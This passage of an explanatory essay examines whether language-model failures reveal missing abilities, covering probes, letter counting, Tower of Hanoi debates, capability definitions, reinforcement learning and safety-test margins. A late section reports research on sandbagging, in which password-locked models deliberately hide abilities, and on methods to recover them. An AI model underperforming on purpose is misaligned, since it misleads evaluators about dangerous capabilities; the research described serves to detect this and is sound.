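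For 56% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Luck could explain some of these cases if the model kept repeating a few wrong names, since the correct one would then have to outrank only those few. Luck is a less likely explanation where the 1,000 attempts contained many different names.

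A probe with enough training could also learn facts that the network lacks, so its success would be weak evidence that the network knows them. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on separate questions and by using a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe therefore could not have memorised the test answers, but it might still have picked up general cues, for example that famous record labels are often correct.

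Wang, Qiu and colleagues give a better answer to this objection in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probe could learn very little from the damaged sentences about which pronoun goes with "cats", so most of that information must have come from the network.

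Across six models, the probe chose the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 79% for sentence probabilities. It also did better than prompts that included examples. The probe was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", so it was not just measuring how likely a sentence is. Although it was trained only on English, it beat the probabilities on most tests in six other languages. However, the probabilities were more accurate in all six models on sentences that leave out words the reader can fill in.

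These results are another reason not to equate a model's competence with its sentence probabilities. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", because they match the verb to the nearby plural "cabinets". A model that predicts text well should account for such mistakes, so it may give an ungrammatical sentence a high probability even though its internal activity reflects the error.

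But a network may contain information that it never uses. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the printer's ink as well as the streets, though someone navigating with it uses only the information about the streets. Yetman counts an internal state as representing something if the system can use the information and the state helps cause its behaviour. To check this, a researcher has to alter the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match, because a probe that only reads the state can't show whether it affects behaviour.

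Gekhman and colleagues used this information to improve accuracy. They let the probe choose among a model's sampled answers, which gave a relative gain of 12% over the model's usual single answer. This suggests an elicitation failure, because the model's weights stayed the same, although the improved system includes a classifier that the researchers had to train. A further relative gain of 40% could not be achieved because the model never produced the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first. A different prompt might elicit them. If only further training does, the model has a training gap in producing these facts, even though it can recognise them.

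## Letter counting and long puzzles

Two failures of language models became famous because the tasks look so easy. Models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and models that did well on mathematics tests could not finish a puzzle with nine disks. In both cases, defenders blamed how the model received the question or the form its answer had to take.

### How "strawberry" reaches a model

OpenAI's GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. Each token is an entry in a long list, and the entry for "berry" doesn't show its two r's. According to *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of spelling tasks, a model can infer the letters inside its tokens only from its training.

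*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 10,000 randomly chosen words. The models had to give the count of every letter in a word, without any working, and the prompt used "strawberry", with its three r's, as the example. GPT-4o did best, getting 17% of the words wrong. Most of the models failed on more than half.

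The models rarely listed letters that were not in the word, and they were far more accurate on letters that occurred once than on repeated ones. When a letter occurred two or three times, their wrong answers were mostly too low. Word frequency made almost no difference. Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30).

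Fu and colleagues also found similar error rates for letters that occur twice inside one token, like the r's in "berry", and letters that occur once in each of two tokens. They concluded that the models recognise letters but cannot count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

The model received tokens in both cases, so the comparison cannot show how well it would have counted separate letters. A model may also have learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two. Miscounts of letters spread over two tokens are harder to explain this way, since the model only has to notice one in each token and add them up. But the prompt didn't let the model write out any steps, so it had to recall the spelling and count within a few forward passes. It may also have guessed a low number, which is usually right because most letters occur in a word once or not at all.

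### Poor eyesight or poor counting

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues use letter counting as an example of a failure that reveals little about a model's ability to think. They compare the failure to a limit of perception because the model has no direct access to the letters. Someone who misreads the bottom line of an eye chart may still know the alphabet. The philosophers cite the study by Fu and colleagues as evidence that models fail at this task, although Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the counting.

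A model can spell "strawberry" correctly and still miscount its r's. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces the answer of a standard model that was asked to count them step by step. The model wrote "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", wrote that it saw one R, and then concluded that there were two. Its later forward passes could read the written-out letters separately, so an inability to see individual letters no longer explains the error. The paper attributes the error to a combination of tokenization and badly learned reasoning. This is a single transcript, but the jump from one to two suggests that the model wasn't counting the letters it had just written.

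The comparison with perception is plausible when a model has to answer at once, but it does not cover this case. Some models may need to learn to use written steps properly before the steps help. Fu and colleagues mention *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which recommends having the model reason before it answers. If that works with the same weights, the wrong answer given without reasoning was an elicitation failure. Fu and colleagues also mention a theoretical limit on how many letters a transformer of a given size can count, but many models are already large enough that it does not constrain them.

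The "strawberry" question is now a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the original question correctly but made mistakes on small variations. In one screenshot, Google's Gemini failed when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and added a confusing remark in brackets. Other screenshots show errors on misspelled words and on a made-up one. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, in which case a correct answer may only show that the model memorized it.

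Screenshots selected to show failures cannot give an error rate, and these are weak evidence about models released since. *CharBench* (2025), a broader test from the same year, found that models averaged 50.3% accuracy at counting letters and finding their positions. To separate the two explanations, a tester could invent words and present each one twice, once normally and once with spaces between the letters. A model that fails only on the normal version probably lacks information about the word's spelling, while one that fails on both has trouble counting.

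### Towers, checkers and boats

On long puzzles, the suspected obstacle is having to write out the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. It compared some of these models with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first moves all the others to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

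M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the solution. Another puzzle requires swapping red and blue checkers along a line. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

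The models had to list every move. A program replayed the list and marked the answer wrong if any move broke the rules or if the last one did not reach the goal. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

The reasoning models solved larger puzzles than the ordinary models did, but their accuracy also fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine. On two of the other puzzles, most models' accuracy collapsed much sooner, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at three actors with their agents (11 moves).

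Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. (He credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) His clearest point was that the study marked models wrong for not solving impossible river-crossing puzzles. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

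Lawsen also argued that long solutions might not fit in the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, but 12 need roughly 41,000 and 13 need 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit. He first calculated a much lower limit on the number of disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, and he corrected this when readers pointed out that they don't. He conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

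In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had already failed with three pairs, and because the first wrong move with ten disks typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves required. This is a good reply to the point about output length, since choosing to stop early would make a list of moves too short but would not explain an illegal move in the middle of it.

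Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The program is good evidence that a model knows the method, perhaps from memory, but not that it can make 32,767 moves without a mistake.

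### One slip in a thousand moves

A model can know the method, follow it nearly all the time and still fail at almost every large puzzle. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other, it completes n disks without error with probability

P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

Because an extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, P(n + 1) = p × P(n)². Each extra disk therefore roughly squares the chance of success, which lowers a 97% chance to about 94% and an 18% chance to about 3%.

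| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in 10¹⁵ | effectively zero |

The last column uses the accuracy per move that would produce DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at eight disks. At nine disks, that accuracy gives a 3% success rate, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average, so the apparent collapse is about what we would expect from a steady error rate. A steady error rate would also explain why supplying the procedure for the tower didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains little from reading it.

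*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a ten-disk tower. The disks had shuffled labels so that a model could not recite a memorised solution, and the prompt stated which disk to move at each step. The rule is that the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models had to produce the first part of the solution, which varied in length. The decline in accuracy fitted a formula for small random errors that build up, and the paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

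Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random token choice as a cause of the errors. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so they made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable one. It did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. Unlucky picks were therefore not the cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong, and those mistakes still add up.

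Other results fit a constant error rate less well. If the chance of error per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point with ten disks as with twelve. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Perhaps it made more errors per move on the larger puzzle, or approached it differently.

Occasional slips in carrying out moves do not explain the river crossing failures. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 moves about 99% of the time, yet the first error came as early as move 4. The models seem not to have found a solution. The same may be true of the checkers puzzle, where the procedure in the prompt was only a search that tries every possible move and backtracks. A model following it would still have had to do the search.

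Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river crossing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with boats for two, including the three-pair puzzle that had defeated most of the earlier study's models, so that failure was not a limit of reasoning models in general. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The difficulty of a crossing therefore depends less on its length than on how hard it is to find a route.

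### When accuracy per step falls

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, devised a task that requires no planning. The prompt assigns a number to each of a set of common words, such as 37 for "apple" and −12 for "chair". On each turn the model receives one word and only has to look up its number and add it to a running total, so the total after "apple" and "chair" is 25.

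Nearly all the models tested, with 4 to 32 billion weights, got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the simple formula overestimated these models' chances.

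To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which points to trouble with long inputs. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but they too got worse when the record contained errors. One possible reason is that next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so errors in the record make further errors more likely.

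This effect cannot explain a model's first mistake, because the record contains no errors before it. On the Tower of Hanoi, one illegal move is enough to fail, so the gradual loss of accuracy over a long input is more relevant to the collapse than the tendency of errors to cause more errors. In the same experiment, the accuracy of reasoning models from the Qwen3 family remained stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. However, the software had removed their old chains of thought between turns. In the puzzles, a model writes the whole solution in one answer, so any early mistake stays in its context.

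The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without written steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step is equally risky, the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s is

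H = ln s / ln p.

By this formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 99.81% accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%, so an improvement of less than 0.2 percentage points multiplied the length by 18. Addition is easier than the tower in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each move of a disk depends on the previous one.

### Puzzles one move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. The output limit therefore didn't cause the failure, but accumulating errors could have, since the model still had to get all 255 moves right.

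A second re-run is harder to reconcile with them. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a program that showed the position after each move and blocked illegal ones. The models could always undo a poor move, but their performance still collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often cycled through the same positions.

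Su and colleagues suggest that models may partly recite a memorised solution when they write it in one go. That solution no longer helps after a wrong turn, and the model has to work out how to continue from an unfamiliar position. If so, knowing the standard solution is a narrower competence than being able to solve the puzzle from any position. But the models could also see all their earlier moves, including the bad ones, so they may have been repeating their own mistakes, as in the addition task. The study ran each test only once and did not connect the reasoning versions of the models to the program.

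The dispute continues with newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine kinds of puzzle to test models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to small errors that compound until the solution is too long for the model to track.

A system built around language models can solve much longer puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, which solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a task of 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system can make only about one error per 1.5 million moves on average, far fewer than the one in a thousand that the paper gives as an example of a good score on an ordinary benchmark.

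## Whether help reveals an ability or supplies it

MAKER solved its puzzle with help from the software around its models. Other models have had help from worked examples, written steps or a probe that picks among their answers. When a model succeeds only with help, it may already have had the ability, or the help may have supplied it.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Soon after OpenAI let outsiders try GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) reminded its users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model produce text. Branwen wrote that nearly every time GPT-3 had failed at a task, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

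The essay *GPT 3* compares testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. A child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose, but hardly any child gets a top score by accident. On a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance at first and over 70% with better prompts. In translation from French, ten worked examples gave worse results than the labels "French:" and "English:" alone, apparently because GPT-3 treated the examples as a story to continue.

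The software around a model can also hide its abilities. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for GPT-3's mistakes through AI Dungeon, an adventure game that ran on its own version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay then gave the failed questions directly to GPT-3, which solved half of them.

Branwen's slogan slightly overstates what successes show, since they may come from luck, a hint or a leaked answer key. Some failures are also good evidence that a model lacks an ability. Branwen tried to teach GPT-3 parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. However many examples he added, the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50% each. If GPT-3 had been picking up the rule but expressing it badly, the probabilities would probably have drifted towards the right answers. GPT-3 might still have done better with the steps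 written out.

### When every failure has an excuse

If the question is whether at least one prompt works, a defender of the model can blame every failure on bad prompting. Critics can't disprove this because they can't try every prompt.

Philosophers faced the same problem with human reasoning. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

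The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show that people lack the competence to reason well. He held that our standard of good reasoning and any theory of people's competence both rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions, so the competence cannot fall short of the standard. He therefore attributed errors to illusions that the experiment creates, missing education, or an experimenter who applies the wrong standard. Edward Stein rejected this argument in *Without Good Reason* (1996) and maintained that whether people reason rationally is an empirical question.

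Cohen may well be right about some of the experiments. But if no result could count against human competence, good results cannot support it either. The same is true of a model's competence if its defenders blame the prompt for every failure.

A claim of hidden competence becomes testable once its defender says what got in the way. Most people choose the right cards when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone who drinks beer must be over a certain age. Perhaps the letters and numbers keep people from using a general ability to reason about rules. Or perhaps people have learned how to catch under-age drinkers and have no such general ability. Psychologists can test these explanations against each other with a rule that is easy to read but unfamiliar.

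For a language model, the defender should name the obstacle before the test and say which changes will remove it. If tokenization is to blame, putting spaces between the letters should help, but a politer request should not. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of questions, measure the score on another, and report the number of prompts tried. Branwen's essay lists common causes of failure: too little room for earlier text, a poor prompt, tokenization and unlucky sampling. He also suggests having the model write out steps for problems that are too long for one forward pass. He considers that language models may be unable to do the task only after ruling these out. Anyone who still blames the prompt then should have to produce a better one.

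The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested a remedy of this kind. Another user had suggested a prompt to make GPT-3 reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions. Davis added three examples and the option of saying "I don't know", and he published every question he ran with the new prompt. GPT-3 still dismissed some meaningful questions as nonsense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. A demonstration with a few chosen questions would have hidden these errors.

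Grzankowski and colleagues think a failure should make us less confident that a system has an ability, unless an explanation compatible with the ability is at least as good as one on which the ability is missing. One of their examples is the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people say two, although it was Noah's Ark, and early or small language models often did the same. A tester can easily check whether they knew this by asking who built the Ark. Someone who answers "Noah" had the knowledge but did not apply it to the first question.

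Researchers can also look for competence by disrupting a model's internal representations. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, count a model as competent to the extent that its answers depend only on the properties that determine the right answer. To fill the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", for example, a model should use the relation between a thing and its category. Disrupting the model's representation of that relation should therefore change its answer, while disrupting any of 13 other relations, such as that of part to whole, should not. They tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older models. The results depend on precise interventions, since damage meant for one relation may spread to others.

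### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin their definition of ability by settling what counts as the model. For a language model, this is the architecture with its trained weights. The tokenizer, the rule for picking tokens, the prompt and the harness are background conditions, which a tester can vary without changing the model. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If testers hold part of the harness fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and a very elaborate harness makes a new model.

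The tester then has to specify the task and what counts as success. For addition, this might be pairs of two-digit numbers and their correct sums.

An ability also requires reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could answer any question correctly by luck, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. But a reliable ability can stay hidden under poor conditions. These premises lead to the definition Harding and Sharadin think most researchers use: a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions.

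They find this too generous. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct only by coincidence. To exclude such cases, they borrow an old idea from philosophy, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. They ask whether the best explanation of a model's output is that it is directed at the task, which doesn't assume that a model can literally try. By their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs are reliably correct whenever they are directed at the task.

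To find out whether an output is directed at addition, the tester makes two kinds of change. If she replaces 23 with 24, the answer should change. If she replaces "+" with "plus", it should stay the same. She discards the outputs that fail either check and calculates

success rate = correct attempts / all attempts.

A system can attempt a task and still fail at it. For example, a program whose sums are always one too high is attempting addition, because it responds to the numbers and ignores the wording. Yetman makes the related point that consistent errors can come from using good information badly, as when a traveller reliably gets lost by holding a good map of Toronto upside down.

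Suppose a program contains a table of every sum of two-digit numbers. It passes both checks and is always right. Harding and Sharadin accept that such a program can add two-digit numbers, since someone who has memorised every Ming vase in existence can pick out the forgeries. But the claim has to be limited to two-digit sums. If the program returns nothing for 123 + 234, the blank doesn't count as an attempt, so a tester who followed the procedure exactly would discard it and find the program perfect at adding numbers of any length. Harding and Sharadin only warn against trusting a result when the model attempts a narrow range of the questions. The tester should therefore publish the share of discarded outputs next to the success rate.

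A leaked answer is easier to detect. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A model that is reciting should fail on new questions of the same kind, but it is less clear how far a tester must reword an old question before memory stops helping. If a company's customers only ask questions that the model has memorised, Harding and Sharadin would say the model has an ability specific to that use, though not the general one.

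One test of whether a hint reveals an ability is whether the same hint still helps when the problem changes. "The answer is 57" fails this test because it doesn't help once the numbers change. "Add the units first and carry the ten" works for every pair of numbers, so a model that needs this hint still counts as able to add. But under the same test, a model with a French–English dictionary in its prompt could count as able to translate French words, even though the dictionary supplied all the French.

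*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model possesses a capability if it shows it with some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not effectively provide the capability. This excludes a prompt that supplies the dictionary but allows a request to imitate a professional translator. The line about carrying the ten falls in between. It supplies the method but none of the sums, so a model that succeeds with it can carry out the procedure but may not have known it. The tester can make either claim as long as she specifies which one she is making.

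### Models that hide an ability on purpose

Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. The fine-tuned model's success is therefore only indirect evidence of what the original can do, but it is good evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning a task needs could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

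To calibrate such a measure, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. The natural measure of success is

recovered share = (score after fine-tuning − score while hiding) / (full score − score while hiding).

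A model that scores 30% while hiding, 70% with the password and 68% after fine-tuning has a recovered share of 95%.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer gives the model more information about what the trainer wants than a single letter does. Examples of one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, and even abilities that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

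Recovery was weaker when the examples were often wrong, and adding more of them did not help. Recovery was also incomplete when models had to explain the mistake in some code. The examples for that task were correct, but the models probably could not imitate them well, since examples in the unlocked model's style closed the gap. If a model can do something that no human can demonstrate, evaluators may have no good examples to give it. Greenblatt and colleagues could still recover most of the performance by rewarding good answers, if they could recognise such answers and the model had decent examples to start from.

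Later studies have looked for alternatives to fine-tuning. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities from sandbagging models, while adding a fixed adjustment to their internal activity failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set an internal value to the level that it has when a model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. (A share above 100% means that the model did slightly better than when it was not hiding anything.)

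Le and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the internal value came close to the honest one. A model may therefore have a hidden ability even if a mild intervention doesn't improve its accuracy. The value that matters differed between models that had learned to sandbag from a prompt, from fine-tuning and from rewards, so a method that works on one of these may fail on another.

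*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one. But these successes all involve models that researchers made for the purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of goals it developed in training. Its exercise used ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often such a team would catch a sandbagger.

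### What 256 tries can show

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of answer that earn a reward more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

One way to find out is to give the model many tries before this training. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

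P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the original models overtook them when given many tries.

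A made-up case with ten problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves each problem in 5% of its tries. After training, it solves each of seven problems in 90% of its tries and never solves the other three. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 63%. With 256 tries per problem, the original model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained one solves only seven.

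Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the models better at finding answers they could already reach, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve. But random guessing can also do well with 256 tries. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a program that guesses at random has a 1% chance per try and gets 92% of the problems right at least once. Luck is not the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, and they found sound reasoning behind some of the rare successes in mathematics.

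Wen and colleagues replied the same year, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a mathematics problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many tries. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends partly on how well it judged.

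In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every try. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some tasks where the original was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters, so the model could not have known them from its earlier training. The model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then enabled it to handle longer combinations as well. This is the clearest case of a new ability, though the model built it from operations it had already learned.

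The evidence suggests that short training on familiar mathematics mostly improves reliability, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add something new. Whether greater reliability counts as a new ability depends on the standard for having one. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries cannot yet do it, so training that raises the rate to 90% supplies the ability. But a user who has a program to check the answers could do almost as well by giving the original model 256 tries.

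### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model at each step.

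The model did not improve between the tests, so the 37 points came from the harness, but they may still reflect the model's own ability. If the harness's features only decide which of the model's earlier observations stay in view, Astra still has to work out the rules of each game, and the features are an aid like pencil and paper. If they also summarise what happened in a way that points to the goal, they supply part of the solution. The harness almost certainly does not contain the answers, because the foundation does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

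A researcher could separate these contributions by switching the features off one at a time and also giving them to a weaker model. If the weaker model gained little, the ability to use the extra context would lie mainly in Astra's weights. If it also came close to 100%, the features would account for much of Astra's result.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Harding and Sharadin would disagree, since they think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. A common harness, like a common prompt, may suit one model and hamper another. But letting every developer use its own software makes it harder to tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. Someone buying a working system can ignore this difficulty, because the model and the software come together.

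### What a failed safety test supports

Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, before deciding how to release them. The developer would like the model to fail these tests, and the evaluator has to ask how strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the ability.

Repeated failure does not rule out an ability, because a model that rarely succeeds can fail many times in a row by chance. If a model fails in all of n independent tries, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3/n. After 256 failures, the limit is about 1.2%. A success rate below that may still matter if an attacker can try thousands of times and recognise a success. The limit also does not apply to other prompts, tools or weights.

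Models with known hidden abilities can help with this second problem. Suppose that a model scores 20% on a dangerous task with ordinary prompts and 44% after fine-tuning, and that the same fine-tuning recovers 80% of the hidden performance in password-locked models. If this model is similar, its full score is about

20% + (44% − 20%) / 0.8 = 50%.

The correction fails in the worst case, when fine-tuning doesn't uncover a hidden ability at all. The score then stays at 20% and the formula gives 20%, just as it would for a model with no hidden ability. Evaluators therefore need evidence that their method works on several kinds of hiding, and some check on whether the model is attempting the task.

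They also need a margin for what other people may do with the model later. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples can't show what a model would gain from tools, a better harness, or a very large training run that teaches it something new. If new tools and prompts have recently added up to 8 points for similar models, the estimate of 50% becomes 58%. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 60%, that is only two points below the threshold.

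In practice the margin is often a matter of judgement. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, advised evaluators in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation to read through the failures, set aside those that a modest fix would remove, and allow for further improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its version of October 2024, called for tests on models without safety training, so that refusals would not hide an ability, and for some headroom in case outsiders later modified or stole the model. It also required new tests once enough improvements in elicitation had accumulated. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

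A failed test can therefore support a claim such as "with these tools, these examples and two weeks of work, our team could not get the model to do this". How long the claim remains useful depends on who has the weights. A developer who keeps them private can restrict the model when someone finds a better way to elicit the ability. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or stop others from fine-tuning them, so it needs a wider safety margin before release.

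## Failures removed by training the same kind of network differently

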